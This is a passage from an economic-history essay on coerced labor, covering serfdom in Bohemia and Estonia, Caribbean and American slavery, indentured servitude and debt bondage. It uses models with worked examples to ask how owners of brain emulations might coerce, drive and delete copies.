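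Many serfs also had to bring oxen or horses. When Klein and Ogilvie counted the animals' work too, the effect was about three times as large. Lords needed teams to haul grain to their breweries and wood to their glassworks. A serf had even fewer good alternatives for his oxen than for himself, because towns had much less use for draft animals than for people and he could not easily hide a team from the lord's officials.

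Towns made almost no difference to labor dues. In the largest effect, 10 percent more access to the bigger towns outside a lord's estate went with about 2 percent more human and animal labor, and this result was not very robust. Klein and Ogilvie think the towns were too small to matter, rather than that they helped serfs and lords equally and the two effects canceled out. Apart from Prague and Cheb, no Bohemian town had 5,000 people, and 43 percent of village households lived on estates with no town at all. Serfs who worked in a town outside the estate without their lord's permission risked punishment.

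The result fits Domar's hypothesis, but differences in households' legal rank could explain some of it. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) note in *Was Domar Right?*, a later version of the study, that a household's rank depended on the size of its holding and determined its dues. Full peasants owed the most days and were the only ones who had to bring animals. A village with more land per household would probably have more full peasants, and so would owe more labor even if its lord never considered scarcity. That could also help explain why the effect was larger for animals. It is less clear why lords had set the dues that way, and scarcity could be part of the reason.

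Klein and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that heavy labor dues caused the land ratios. Most villages had a founding charter, often medieval, that fixed the number and size of the farms. Serfs could not legally divide or combine farms, and neither lord nor village could change them without long negotiations. Serfs also could not move away to escape the dues.

The later version covers 11,336 villages and again finds heavier dues where there was more land per household. Klein and colleagues base the test on the fact that Bohemian lords used both forced and hired labor, rather than on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which would require comparable data on prices, outside options and institutions in several countries. Those data do not survive. A serf with more land has more to do at home, so he asks for higher pay to work for the lord and is more likely to shirk his compulsory days.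 Wages and monitoring both cost the lord more, and theory doesn't predict which cost will rise faster.

They also report that the state kept Bohemian lords from competing for one another's serfs, as it did in Russia. This fits the model's assumption that employers do not bid for workers, but it makes Bohemia weak evidence about a country whose government would not prevent such competition.

### Three plagues in Estonia

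*Contagious Coercion* (Raster 2023) studies what happened when plague struck people who were already serfs in Estonia, where German-speaking nobles owned most of the land under Swedish and then Russian rule. Plague broke out there in the early 1600s, in 1657 and in 1710–12. The last outbreak cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000.

The severity varied greatly even between neighbors, and in 1710–12 some manors lost no one while others lost every serf. Raster found that, among manors in the same county, death rates could not be predicted from many earlier characteristics, including population density, soil, distance to roads and existing labor dues. Deaths were therefore close to a random shock to the labor supply, which the Bohemian study does not have.

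Estonian manors kept written records of what each serf household owed. Raster used them to measure how many days of labor households owed per week for each Haken, a unit of land equal to about 6 hectares of suitable soil. Most households had half a Haken or less. Measuring labor per Haken accounts for the fact that bigger farms owed more days.

| Plague | Manors | Average days per Haken in the next records used | Extra days with a one-standard-deviation larger population loss |
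|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1600s | 99 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| 1657 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 1710–12 | 460 | 27.5 | 2.2 |

All three estimates are positive, but only the last is large enough to matter much to a serf. Raster had no direct count of deaths for the two earlier plagues and had to infer them from changes in population, which could also reflect war or migration. For 1710–12 he had death counts from a survey made for the Russian tsar. When he used them to isolate the population loss caused by the plague, the estimated effect rose to about 5.3 extra days per Haken, on an average of 26.9. He suggests that the simpler estimate was too low because people had moved into the emptied manors. The standard error of the larger estimate is almost half its size, though, so the real effect could be much smaller.

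We might expect this result in Estonia, because the nobles controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, and serfs were easy to recognize because they spoke a different language. Raster reports that scarcity had a stronger effect where serfs had fewer outside options. Peasants' moves after the abolition of serfdom in 1816–19 are a more direct sign that outside options mattered. Peasants still owed labor for their land but could now move if they registered with the police, and those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.28 fewer days per Haken per week.

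### Master and servant law in Britain

Coercion also responded to demand in an economy of wage workers. Until 1875, workers who left before their contracts ended could face criminal prosecution under Britain's Master and Servant Acts. In a 2009 paper, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman used changes in labor demand to study how these laws operated in the nineteenth century. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, this evidence is consistent with the price effect, in which employers coerce more when labor becomes more valuable. Unlike serfs, British workers could look for another job when their contracts ended, but until then the law lowered the value of leaving, much as g does in the model.

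### An owner who holds the only hardware

A serf who reached a town could feed himself there, but an emulation needs hardware to run. If its owner controls the only hardware that can run it, leaving means not running, and ū is the value the emulation places on that. Some emulations might regard being paused as a minor inconvenience and others as death. Another host's hardware would help only if that host offered better terms. If most hosts were coercive, γ would be close to 1 and the outside option would be poor even for a copy that could move.

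Control of the hardware would also lower η, because an owner could slow or stop a copy with a command, whereas a lord had to feed guards. The main remaining deterrent to coercion would be the risk of being discovered and prosecuted.

In the worked example, suppose η falls from 2 to 0.1 while Px stays at 1.643 and ū at 0.2. The formula now gives a negative wage, but the worker has nothing to pay with, so the wage stops at zero. The owner does best with coercion of 2.2 and effort of 0.87, which he gets entirely through the threat of punishment. Output minus the worker's cost of effort is highest when effort is only 0.62. Raising effort to 0.87 cuts this net value from 0.67 to 0.28, but the owner profits because the worker bears the extra cost.

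Cheap copying would increase the supply of workers and lower the price of what they produce. In the model a lower price reduces coercion, but the reduction can be small when coercion is nearly free. If Px drops to 0.5, less than a third of its earlier value, the owner still demands an effort of 0.71. The copy's output is then worth 0.36 on average, less than the 0.53 disutility of its effort, but the owner still makes money before paying for hardware.

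A legal right to move would raise ū if other hosts were willing to compete for the copy. Bohemian lords depended on the state to return their runaways and to stop other lords from hiring them. An owner who held the only usable hardware would not need this help, so the copy would remain bound even if the government did nothing to enforce the owner's control.

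## Worker deaths and replacement costs on Caribbean and American plantations

Serf families raised their own children on their own plots, so a lord paid little for his next generation of workers. A slaveholder in the Americas had to pay for replacements, either by buying captives from Africa or by feeding children for years before they did much work. This cost affected how owners treated the workers they already had, and it is the cost that copying would reduce most.

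### Jamaica and Virginia

Slave ships landed about 10.7 million Africans in the Americas, 5.1 million of them in the Caribbean and fewer than 390,000 in North America. According to Dunn (2014), in *A Tale of Two Plantations*, the gap arose because the enslaved population in North America grew through births, while in the Caribbean deaths exceeded births. Caribbean planters therefore kept buying more Africans.

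| | Jamaica | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Africans sold to local planters | over 800,000 (1655–1807) | about 101,000 (1607–1778) |
| People of African descent in 1807 | 385,000 | 410,000 |

Sheridan (1983) roughly estimated how fast Jamaica's slave population would have shrunk without new captives: about 3.5 percent a year until 1750, 2.7 percent between 1750 and 1775, and 2 percent in the last twenty-five years of the century. At 3.5 percent, an estate that bought nobody would lose half its workers in about twenty years. These are net losses, deaths minus births, so the death rate itself was higher. In the United States before the Civil War, the slave population grew by about 25 percent a decade through births alone, which doubles a population in about thirty years.

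Dunn followed one plantation in each colony through its owners' lists. On Mesopotamia, a Jamaican sugar estate, bookkeepers recorded 420 births and 751 deaths between 1762 and 1833. The owners started with 268 slaves and bought 415 more. Seven people escaped for good, the owners freed twelve and sold four persistent runaways off the island, and 329 were left at the end. The population averaged a little over 300, with about 3 deaths and fewer than 2 births per 100 people each year. The true rates were both higher, because the bookkeepers seem to have left out many infants who died within days.

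At Mount Airy in Virginia, births exceeded deaths by 293 between 1809 and 1863. The owners had more slaves than they needed there, so they sold some and sent others 800 miles to new cotton plantations in Alabama, which broke up families. Dunn writes in Commonplace's *From Minnesota to Barbados, Jamaica, Virginia, and Alabama* that women at Mount Airy worked less hard, ate better and were exposed to less disease than women at Mesopotamia in Jamaica. Nearly half the women at Mesopotamia had no children.

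Although many slaves in the United States died young, the slave population grew because mothers had so many children. The economic historian Richard Steckel found that 46 percent of slave children died before the age of fifteen, compared with 28 percent of white children in the South.

### Buying a captive or rearing a child

Suppose that a child costs £4 a year to keep and earns nothing before the age of ten. (All the amounts in this example are invented.) The owner spends £40, but he could have lent each £4 at interest instead. With an interest rate of r, he has given up, by the child's tenth birthday,

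4 × [(1 + r)¹⁰ − 1] ÷ r

At 10 percent interest this comes to about £64, and at 5 percent to about £50.

Many children died before they could work, so the cost of raising each survivor included what the owner had spent on those who died. Suppose four in ten die, one each at ages one, three, five and seven. Pregnancy and nursing also took women out of the fields, so suppose each birth costs the owner £5 in lost work.

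| Cost of each child who reaches ten | Interest at 10 percent | Interest at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only, no deaths | £64 | £50 |
| Four in ten die | £85 | £65 |
| Four in ten die, and each birth costs £5 of work | £106 | £79 |

Suppose that an adult captive costs £60 and that one in five dies soon after arrival, so each survivor costs £75. A planter who pays 10 percent interest saves £31 by buying captives rather than rearing children, while one who pays 5 percent saves only £4. If the price of captives rises to £80, each survivor costs £100. The planter who pays 5 percent would then save money by rearing children, while the one who pays 10 percent would still save by buying.

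The example makes rearing look more profitable than it was in one way, since an adult captive could do a full day's work and a ten-year-old could not. It makes rearing look less profitable in another, because owners put children to work before the age of ten. Higman (1986), in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*, reports that children generally worked from the age of five, weeding and gathering grass.

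In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson suggests that through most of history interest rates were too high for rearing slaves to be profitable, so slave populations dwindled until a war replenished them, and owners often worked their slaves to death. He thinks the American South was unusual because interest rates were low, peace lasted, and the law banned slave imports. But the ban cannot explain how the growth of the South's slave population began, because births already exceeded deaths among slaves in Maryland and Virginia by about 1710, almost a century before the United States banned imports.

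Some historians have even argued that Jamaican planters tried to prevent births. The historian Michael Tadman doubts this because buyers in the British West Indies paid 5 to 10 percent of the price of an adult man for a one-year-old, about the same proportion as in the United States. Buyers would not have paid for infants if raising them were sure to lose money. Planters may instead have done little to help mothers while they could buy captives cheaply.

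Captives were cheap to planters partly because families in Africa had borne the cost of raising them, and slave traders paid only for capture and transport. Khan (2022) compared the output of enslaved workers in the West Indies with that of workers in West Africa and concluded that shipping costs and the many deaths erased any gain in world output from moving captives. Planters could therefore profit from buying captives even though the trade as a whole did not increase world output.

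### How hard to drive

In *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, Barzel (1977) argues that an owner who cared only about money would demand the amount of work that left the most output after paying for the food it required. He would not starve a slave, just as the owner of a truck would not leave it without gasoline, and he would pace the work so that the slave lasted. But how long he would want the slave to last depends on the price of a replacement.

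In another invented example, harder driving adds £4 to a slave's yearly output and raises the yearly death rate from 2 percent to 6 percent. The owner gains £4 a year and loses, on average, an extra 4 percent of the price of a replacement. Driving pays as long as

4 > 0.04 × replacement cost

which is true while a replacement costs less than £100.

| Replacement cost | Extra yearly loss from deaths | Owner's yearly gain from harder driving |
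|---|---|---|
| £50 | £2 | £2 |
| £100 | £4 | nothing |
| £150 | £6 | −£2 |

If the annual death rate were the same at every age, a slave could expect to live another fifty years at 2 percent but only about seventeen at 6 percent. In the first row, the owner shortens each slave's life expectancy by more than thirty years for an extra £2 a year.

The £100 limit is the value of the extra output divided by the rise in the death rate, so it varies with the work. If driving workers harder added £12 a year for the same rise in the death rate, it would be profitable as long as a replacement cost less than £300.

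Debt could make owners more impatient than this calculation allows for. Radburn, in *[M]anaged at first as if they were beasts*, studied Egypt, a Jamaican sugar plantation whose owner, John Cope, bought twenty-five Africans in 1754 and 1755. The usual advice was to introduce new arrivals to work slowly, since many were ill from the voyage and unused to local diseases. Cope's overseer, Thomas Thistlewood, copied this advice into his commonplace book from Richard Beckford, who owned almost a thousand slaves. Thistlewood then sent most of the newcomers to work within a week. Cope owed a great deal, partly for buying these same people, and sugar prices were high. If he had rested them for two years, prices might have fallen and his creditors might have demanded payment before the newcomers became productive.

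Thistlewood also flogged and tortured the Africans, and raped all eight of the women. Five of the twenty-five were dead by the end of 1760. Three of them, or 12 percent of the group, died within three years of arriving, slightly below the 15 to 20 percent that historians usually give for the British Caribbean. Violence and overwork probably contributed to the deaths, but Radburn also blames illnesses from the voyage, and one woman drowned herself after a fight with another.

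### When the British slave trade ended

After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, planters could no longer buy captives from British ships. If the replacement account is right, slaves should then have become more expensive, owners should have taken more care of them, and deaths should have fallen.

Planters acted as if they expected a shortage. In the 1790s, which the website History in Focus calls the peak of the trade, British ships carried more than 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic, mostly to the Caribbean. According to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*, the rising cost of African slaves in the late eighteenth century was one reason some owners began to treat theirs better. After 1807, traders moved slaves from poorer colonies such as the Bahamas to new sugar land, where planters paid the highest prices.

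But a ban on imports does not guarantee a price high enough to protect slaves from overwork. Buyers then pay what a slave's future work is worth to them. If a slave nets £8 a year, interest is 8 percent and 2 in 100 die each year, the price is £80, ignoring aging. If driving the slave harder adds £4 a year but raises the death rate to 6 percent, the slave is worth about £86, so the owner still gains. Falling sugar prices after 1807 also weakened the protection, because they lowered the income from each slave and so the price of a replacement.

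The population figures seem to count against the replacement account. Higman found that the number of slaves in the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. In Jamaica, the gap between deaths and births widened between 1817 and 1832, which some historians have taken as a sign of worsening conditions.

*Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward 2022) gives a better explanation by separating the last Africans from people born on the island. Most of the widening gap came from the Africans, who were growing old, while the island-born were replacing themselves by the late 1820s. Infants and young children survived at much higher rates. Because owners would wait years for those children to do useful work, Ward infers that slaveholders were planning for the long term and did not expect emancipation soon. Ward (2023) adds that most owners took deliberate measures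 to encourage births.

Without new arrivals, the slave population of Demerara-Essequibo, on the South American mainland, grew older. According to Higman's figures, the average age rose from 25 in 1817 to 30 in 1832, and the share of slaves over fifty rose from 4.3 to 14.1 percent. An older population would have more deaths and fewer births even if every owner had treated his slaves better.

Ward's evidence supports the replacement-cost explanation because it compares only island-born people, which removes the effect of the aging African-born population. But it does not isolate replacement cost as the cause, because from 1823 the British government also pressed the colonies to improve treatment, and owners knew that abolitionists were reading the registers.

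The result at Mesopotamia was much less encouraging. Joseph Foster Barham II, who owned the estate from 1789 and voted for abolition as a member of Parliament, stopped buying newly arrived Africans in 1792, fifteen years before Britain banned the trade. *Surviving slavery* (Forster and Smith 2011) found that the estate then sent more and more women to work in the cane fields. According to Smith's *Research Sketch*, women who came to the estate after 1792 had a 55 to 75 percent higher risk of death than women who had come earlier.

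Managers moved people to lighter jobs when their health failed, so simply comparing field workers with other slaves would have made fieldwork look safer than it was. Forster and Smith therefore estimated how long each slave would have lived without ever working in the fields, and found that continuous fieldwork shortened survival by about 30 percent. They suggest that women's death rate may have been higher because women were used more in the fields. Barham also kept buying slaves from other Jamaican estates, and some of the women he bought may have arrived in poor health.

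Field work shifted toward women on many estates. Slave traders had brought between 150 and 180 men for every 100 women, but after 1815 most colonies had more women than men, and men had more ways to leave field work. Higman reports that in the sugar colonies over 80 percent of women were field workers at about age thirty, while the share of men in field work peaked at about 65 percent at age twenty and then fell.

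The driving sum is consistent with this result. When workers are scarce, replacing one costs more, but an extra hour from each of those who remain is also worth more. If scarcity raises the gain from harder driving from £4 to £6, the replacement price above which it loses money rises from £100 to £150, so an owner may go on driving at a price that would have stopped him before. Children gained more clearly, because an owner who could no longer buy adults had no other source of future workers.

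### The part played by sugar

Tadman argues that sugar made Caribbean slavery deadly, and that cheap captives were not enough to do so. Cut cane spoils, so planters had to get it to the mill quickly and ran the mills day and night from October to January. Witnesses told the United States Treasury in 1846 that the boiling season meant about seventy days of eighteen hours' work. Planters wanted strong men for this work and continually bought them, which left few women to have children.

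Southern Louisiana is a good place to test this because its sugar planters bought slaves from Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas instead of Africa. These slaves had not just crossed the Atlantic or come from a country with very different diseases. The sugar planters still bought two men for every woman, while cotton planters elsewhere in the Lower South bought about as many women as men.

Tadman estimated how many slaves the sugar parishes had bought and subtracted that number from the growth in their slave population. Without these purchases, the slave population would have fallen by at least 6 percent in the 1840s and 13 percent in the 1850s. He thinks 13 percent is more accurate for both decades. The country's slave population grew by 27.8 percent in the 1840s and 23.4 percent in the 1850s. His estimate depends on incomplete shipping records and traders' own counts, but the gap between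 the parishes and the country is large.

For the 1850s, he attributed 44 percent of the gap between the sugar parishes and the rest of the country to extra deaths among people aged ten and over, and about 22 percent to the shortage of women. The other third or so came from low fertility among the women who were there and from deaths of young children. Malaria does not explain the difference, since cotton parishes in western Louisiana had just as much of it and no shortage of children.

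These results count against Fogel and Engerman's argument that Caribbean birth rates were low because African mothers breastfed for two years or more. The women of Louisiana's sugar parishes were mostly American-born and still had few children.

The deaths in Louisiana also count against a simple version of the replacement account, because they continued even though planters there had to pay American prices for slaves. But sugar planters earned an unusual amount from extra work during the harvest, when a few idle hours could ruin cane already cut. A planter deciding how hard to drive people would weigh that gain against the price of a replacement, and a large enough gain makes driving them profitable even when they are expensive.

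Tadman himself says that sugar produced a lasting population decline only where planters could also buy slaves, and Barbados fits this. It was a sugar island, but by 1807 only about one slave in ten there had come from Africa, and in 1817 there were 84 men for every 100 women. Its slaves had more births than deaths in the last years of slavery. *Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment* (Smith 2018) describes another exception, the Grand Sable sugar estate on St Vincent, where births also exceeded deaths. Defenders of slavery cited the estate as proof that slaves were treated well, but one estate could not prove that, especially when most others on sugar islands were losing people.

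### Disposable people

The sociologist Kevin Bales similarly argued in *Disposable People* (1999) that modern slaves had become cheap because population growth and the uprooting of the rural poor had produced so many vulnerable people. Slaveholders today, he wrote, use people while they are profitable and then abandon them, because they do not want to own someone for life and have to feed a sick or aging worker. In a 2010 talk, Bales put the average price of a person at about $90, compared with about $40,000 in today's money through most of history.

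The mechanism is plausible, but the two prices are hard to compare. Illegal sales leave no public records, and Siddharth Kara, another researcher on trafficking, has put the average modern price at several hundred dollars. Many of these sums are probably loans. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that debt bondage accounts for most slavery today, and an employer who lends a family $90 expects them to pay it back. A Southern planter who paid $1,318 bought a lifetime of work, and if he bought a woman he also owned her children. That price was near the top of the American market, just before the Civil War, so it does not represent four thousand years of slavery.

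An employer also has to find, move and train a new worker, and sometimes bribe officials to keep them. These costs can exceed the price of the person, and they belong in any calculation of how hard an employer would drive workers. So a low price probably makes workers easier to discard, but neither $90 nor $40,000 measures how much easier.

### Deleting a copy and starting another

If an emulation became exhausted, despairing or rebellious, its owner could delete it and start another copy from the template, without waiting for a slave ship or raising a child. The new copy would have the training and mood that the original had when the owner saved the file.

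Suppose it costs £1 to load a copy and tell it what to do. In the driving example, the extra deaths then cost the owner 4 pence a year, and the extra work still brings in £4. Even if harder driving ruined every copy within a year, the owner would profit whenever it added more than about £1 of output.

Cheap replacement could also shorten a copy's life when nobody was driving it especially hard. Imagine a copy that earns $100 on its first day and $1 less on each later day as it tires or loses interest, and suppose that briefing a new copy costs $50. If the owner replaces each copy after T days, he earns on average

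100 − (T − 1)/2 − 50/T

dollars a day. This is highest when T is 10. If better briefing notes cut the cost from $50 to $2, the best time to replace a copy is after two days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed this kind of routine ending of emulations as "casual death". Whether it deserves that name depends on whether a copy loses anything important when another with the same memories, up to the last save, carries on in its place.

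The owner would lose whatever the deleted copy had learned since that save. A copy that had spent a year learning a client's business might be expensive to replace, so its owner would have a reason to keep it content, or at least to save it before it wore out. He would have much less reason to look after a copy whose work any fresh copy could do.

Sugar planters chose strong young men and accepted that a workforce with few women would not replace itself. An owner of emulations could use only copies of the most productive person he had scanned and never run short of workers.

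The template would therefore be the asset worth protecting. Backups would guard it against accidental loss, but a thief who took one file could start a rival workforce. The template would also go out of date as jobs changed, so the owner would sometimes need to train a copy in new skills and save the result. Any damage to that copy's mental health would pass to every worker started from it, so the owner would have good reason to treat it carefully. That reason would not apply to copies he never meant to save.

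## Indentured servants, debt bondage and people who sold themselves

The captives whom planters bought had no say in the sale, but many other people entered bondage by agreement because they needed a passage, a loan or food and could offer only their work in return. Emulations might be bound in the same way, since Hanson expects the first people scanned to be volunteers.

### Paying for a passage with years of work

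In 1620 an unskilled laborer in England could earn £10 to £15 in a full year, according to the wage records in Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984). Passage to Virginia cost £6, or five to seven months' pay, and most of a laborer's pay went on basic necessities. Borrowing the fare was hardly easier than saving it, because a London lender had little hope of collecting from someone in Virginia.

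In 1619 the Virginia Company, which ran the colony, settled on paying for migrants' passage and selling planters the right to several years of their work. It had also tried renting servants out, but so many died or ran away that it could not have judged which losses were the master's fault. Selling the contracts avoided this problem because the planter bore the loss.

Merchants later took over the business. A migrant signed a contract, called an indenture, with a merchant in England, who shipped him to a named colony and sold the contract to a planter. The planter fed and housed the servant and paid him freedom dues, in money or goods, at the end of the term. The planter could also sell the rest of the term to someone else. Over half of the Europeans who came to the colonies between the 1640s and the American Revolution were indentured servants.

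Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, starts from the fact that the fare was the same for everyone. Upkeep and freedom dues also varied little, so each servant owed about the same sum, and those who produced more should have repaid it sooner. He tested this on contracts that officials had registered in Middlesex in 1683–84 and in London in 1718–59. Adults nearly always served four years, so he compared the terms of servants under 21, about 2,000 of them in the London records. A typical man of twenty with no recorded trade, bound for Pennsylvania, served about four and a half years. Other servants' terms differed from his as follows:

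| Difference, other things equal | Change in the term |
|---|---|
| Aged 15 | 2 years 2 months longer |
| Aged 17 | 9 months longer |
| Metalworker or builder | 4 months shorter |
| Able to sign his name | 1 month shorter |
| Going to Jamaica | 3 months shorter |
| Going to Antigua | 5 months shorter |
| Going to Maryland | 4 months longer |

Until the age of 17, girls served 5 to 15 percent less time than boys. Servants for the mainland who signed in August served almost six months less than those who signed in January, probably because more ships were leaving and merchants did not have to feed them for as long in port. Servants going to the West Indies got terms about five months shorter when sugar prices were highest than when they were lowest. The servants' recorded characteristics account for a little over half of the variation in terms.

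Servants bound for the West Indies served shorter terms, which suggests that they had some bargaining power. Higher death rates there should have made a servant worth less and his term longer. But the work was harsh, freed servants had little chance of getting land, and sugar planters could afford to pay for labor, so people who agreed to go got better contracts.

### Why the usual term was four years

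If the planter had to recover a fixed sum, the term should be roughly

term = cost of delivering the servant ÷ yearly surplus

Galenson derived his estimates of servants' yearly earnings from their terms, so the estimates cannot be used to explain those terms. Maryland courts' valuations of dead people's estates are a better check. On average, the courts valued a man with four years left to serve at £8.95. At 10 percent interest, that is the present value of £2.82 a year for four years, so £2.82 is a fair estimate of what a planter expected to gain each year after paying for upkeep.

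| Cost of delivery | Term without interest | Term with 10 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| £5, the fare alone after about 1650 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| £7.50 | 2.7 years | 3.2 years |
| £10, a high estimate of the full cost | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |

The fare alone explains only about half of a four-year term. The merchant also had to recruit servants, feed them before they sailed and bear the loss if they died at sea. If he spent £7.50 on each servant and one in six died on the way (an invented death rate), each survivor cost him £9, which would take about four years to recover. The Maryland servants had also survived their first year in the colony, so a new arrival was worth somewhat less and would have needed a longer term.

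Four years was also the minimum term. Highly skilled adults could have repaid the debt sooner, but planters usually offered them a salary instead of a shorter term. In 1759 Walter Tullideph, a planter in Antigua, hired a 22-year-old accountant who thought four years was too long. Tullideph had him sign for four years anyway and gave him a certificate canceling the last year.

### Did servants get a fair price?

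Many German migrants to Pennsylvania used a variant of the system in which a passenger sailed first and promised to pay the fare on arrival. If he could not find the money within about two weeks, he had to sell himself into service to raise it. He was in a weak position because he had little time and could not look freely for a better offer.

*The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804* (Grubb, 1988) uses 4,455 contracts of German and British servants to examine whether buyers exploited them. Counting what the buyer paid for their passage, servants received on average as much as free workers already living there. Grubb attributes this to competition among the buyers. What servants received varied mostly with their productivity, the restrictions in their contracts and how pleasant the work was.

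This is good evidence that a bonded worker need not be underpaid when employers have to outbid each other at the time of sale. But servants also gave up the freedom to marry or change masters, and a master could sell them. If free workers earned the same without these restrictions, the servants were probably somewhat worse off, although the contract guaranteed them food and work.

Once the contract was signed, competition no longer protected the servant, and colonial law allowed masters to lengthen the term. Runaways usually had to serve extra time several times as long as their absence. A woman who had a child served extra time to make up for the work she had missed.

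### Why planters switched to slaves

In the late 1670s, estates in Maryland still held almost four servants for every slave. Within a few decades, planters in the Chesapeake, South Carolina and the West Indies relied mainly on slaves. *White servitude and the growth of black slavery in colonial America* (Galenson 1981) describes this change in two steps. Planters first replaced servants with slaves in the fields, and later trained slaves in crafts to replace the skilled servants too. The paper attributes the timing of both steps to the relative costs of servants and slaves.

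A planter could compare servants and slaves by the yearly cost of buying each. A servant bought for £9 on a four-year contract costs about £2.84 a year at 10 percent interest. Suppose a slave costs £20 and has a 4 percent chance of dying each year (both figures are invented). Interest and the risk of death come to 14 percent of £20, or £2.80 a year, so the planter has little reason to prefer either. If servants become scarce and their price rises to £12, each costs £3.79 a year, and the planter would pay up to £27 for a slave.

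Fewer English people signed indentures in the last quarter of the seventeenth century, when wages in England were rising and England's Caribbean islands had run out of land to offer. In 1675 the Council and Assembly of Barbados complained to the king that few English servants came now that there was no land to give them at the end of their terms. African captives, unlike English servants, could not refuse to go to the islands.

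Slaves took longer to replace servants in skilled work because training newly arrived Africans was expensive. Barzel suggests that white servitude ended before slavery partly because an escaped white servant was hard to tell apart from a free colonist.

### Indian indenture after slavery

Indenture returned in the nineteenth century, after Britain abolished slavery and sugar planters wanted workers who would accept plantation labor. About 775,000 indentured Indians and Chinese went to the West Indies and South America, and many others went to Mauritius and elsewhere in the Indian Ocean. Indians usually signed for five years, and colonial courts could jail them for missing work. The system remained legal until 1917.

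About 45 million Europeans migrated to the Americas between 1846 and 1920, almost all of them free. Galenson explains the contrast with indentured Indian migrants by comparing the cost of migrating with what migrants could save. Fares from Britain to the United States had fallen sharply by about 1830 and European incomes were rising, so Europeans could save for the passage or borrow from relatives. Most Indian laborers were too poor to do either.

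The historian Hugh Tinker called Indian indenture "a new system of slavery", and Stanziani's *Bondage* includes it among the extreme forms of dependency that followed slavery in the colonies. Many Asian migrants to the West Indies chose not to go home when their contracts ended, but this shows only that they preferred life there as free people to returning, not that they had been well treated under indenture.

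### A debt that cannot be paid off

In South Asia today, debt bondage often begins when a family borrows from a landlord, quarry contractor or brick kiln owner to pay for food, medical treatment or a wedding. The family promises to work for the lender until it has repaid the loan. On paper, these workers are freer than indentured servants were, because they have the right to leave as soon as the debt is repaid.

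But the lender is also the employer. He sets the wage, keeps the accounts, and may charge for food, tools and days missed through illness. The debt changes each year as follows:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) − (wages − upkeep − deductions)

The debt shrinks only if it is smaller than the family's yearly surplus divided by the interest rate. In an invented example, a family earns 12,000 rupees a year more than it needs to live on and owes 50,000 rupees at 20 percent. The limit is 60,000, so the family can repay the debt in about ten years. If the employer deducts 3,000 rupees a year for spoiled bricks and rainy days, the limit falls to 45,000. The debt then grows to 51,000 in the first year and keeps growing. A large enough doctor's bill would have the same effect.

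An employer who uses debt to hold workers does not need the money back, because the debt keeps the family working for low wages. He may be glad to lend more when someone falls ill. Parents may have to put their children to work to keep up with the payments, or leave them the debt. A fixed term protects a worker better than a balance that the employer calculates, although colonial masters also found ways to extend terms.

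The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022) that 27.6 million people, about 3.5 in every thousand, were in forced labor in 2021. Of these, 15.1 million were in Asia and the Pacific. These totals include forced labor imposed by governments and in the sex trade, and they do not count debt bondage in South Asia separately. The 2017 edition attributed to debt bondage about half of the forced labor that private employers imposed outside the sex trade. All of these figures are estimates from surveys, and people in bondage are hard to survey.

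### Selling oneself or a child in a famine

People have also sold themselves outright, or sold their children, when they could not get food. According to a history of slavery in Muslim Africa cited by Barzel, famine sales of children may have been widespread. One British official who tried to stop the trade intercepted 200 children in less than three months.

Barzel argues that poor parents may sell a child because a slaveholder can afford to raise the child and they cannot. Feeding the child may cost more now than the parents can pay, even if the child's future work would more than cover it. Free parents cannot borrow against that work, because nobody can make the child repay. An owner can take what the child later earns, so he may be willing to pay for the food. On this argument, a law against slavery can take an option away from a starving family.

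The price of a child in a famine would usually be low, though, because many families are selling at once and buyers also have to pay famine prices for food. That parents accept it shows only that the alternative is worse.

Barzel makes a similar point about prisoners of war. A Portuguese official claimed that slavery had saved captives whom their captors would otherwise have killed. Barzel answers that the number of prisoners depends partly on the market for slaves. The same may be true of famine sales and loans, so an arrangement can be each person's best option and still make their other options worse.

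### Why a lender would want the borrower himself

Barzel argues that even when a borrower's future earnings can repay a loan, the lender may want to own him if the loan is costly to police. Suppose a man needs £8 a year to live and could produce £20 if driven as hard as possible, but would produce £15 if left to himself. A lender who is owed £5 a year can leave him free, because he can pay and still have £2 to spare. A lender who is owed £11 a year can collect only if the man produces at least £19, which leaves him at most £1 to spare. The man then has a strong incentive to slack, hide his income or disappear. The lender would have to watch him constantly, and it may be cheaper to take possession of him.

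A borrower could avoid this risk by offering weaker security and paying more interest, but Barzel thinks those who pledged themselves found the higher interest too costly. In Barbados in 1640, a planter named Richard Atkinson borrowed 2,000 pounds of cotton and agreed that the lender could take him as a servant for six years if he did not repay it. Such agreements seem to have been unusual. Galenson argues that lenders could enforce local debts cheaply and so did not need the borrower's body as security, while the debts of migrants who crossed an ocean were much harder to enforce. This fits Barzel's explanation well.

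Lenders used other security where the law would not enforce bondage. According to a historian whom Galenson quotes, creditors of Chinese migrants in nineteenth-century California could reach the migrants' families in China, who were in effect hostages. In Italy and Greece, lenders took mortgages on the land of migrants' relatives.

Barzel also predicts that people enslaved for debt would be treated better than captives, because most owed less than the full value of what they could produce. They should have had more to live on, more freedom of movement and an easier time buying their freedom. In Egypt under the Ptolemies, slavery for debt generally ended when the debtor had paid, and owners usually could not sell debtors abroad. In a comparison of African societies, the Ibo and Ila practiced voluntary slavery and routinely freed slaves, while the Kanuri and Zanzibaris had no voluntary slavery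 and kept people enslaved for generations. But most of Barzel's sources do not separate debtors from captives, and he admits that he may have passed over cases that do not fit. One such case is debt that passes from parents to children in South Asia. His prediction assumes that the debt is fixed, so it does not apply when an employer can add to it.

### Could a ban help the people who choose bondage?

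The economist Garance Genicot argued in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom: A Paradox of Voluntary Choice* (2002) that banning bonded labor could help even people who accept it because it is their best option, since the availability of bonded contracts can keep better kinds of credit from developing.

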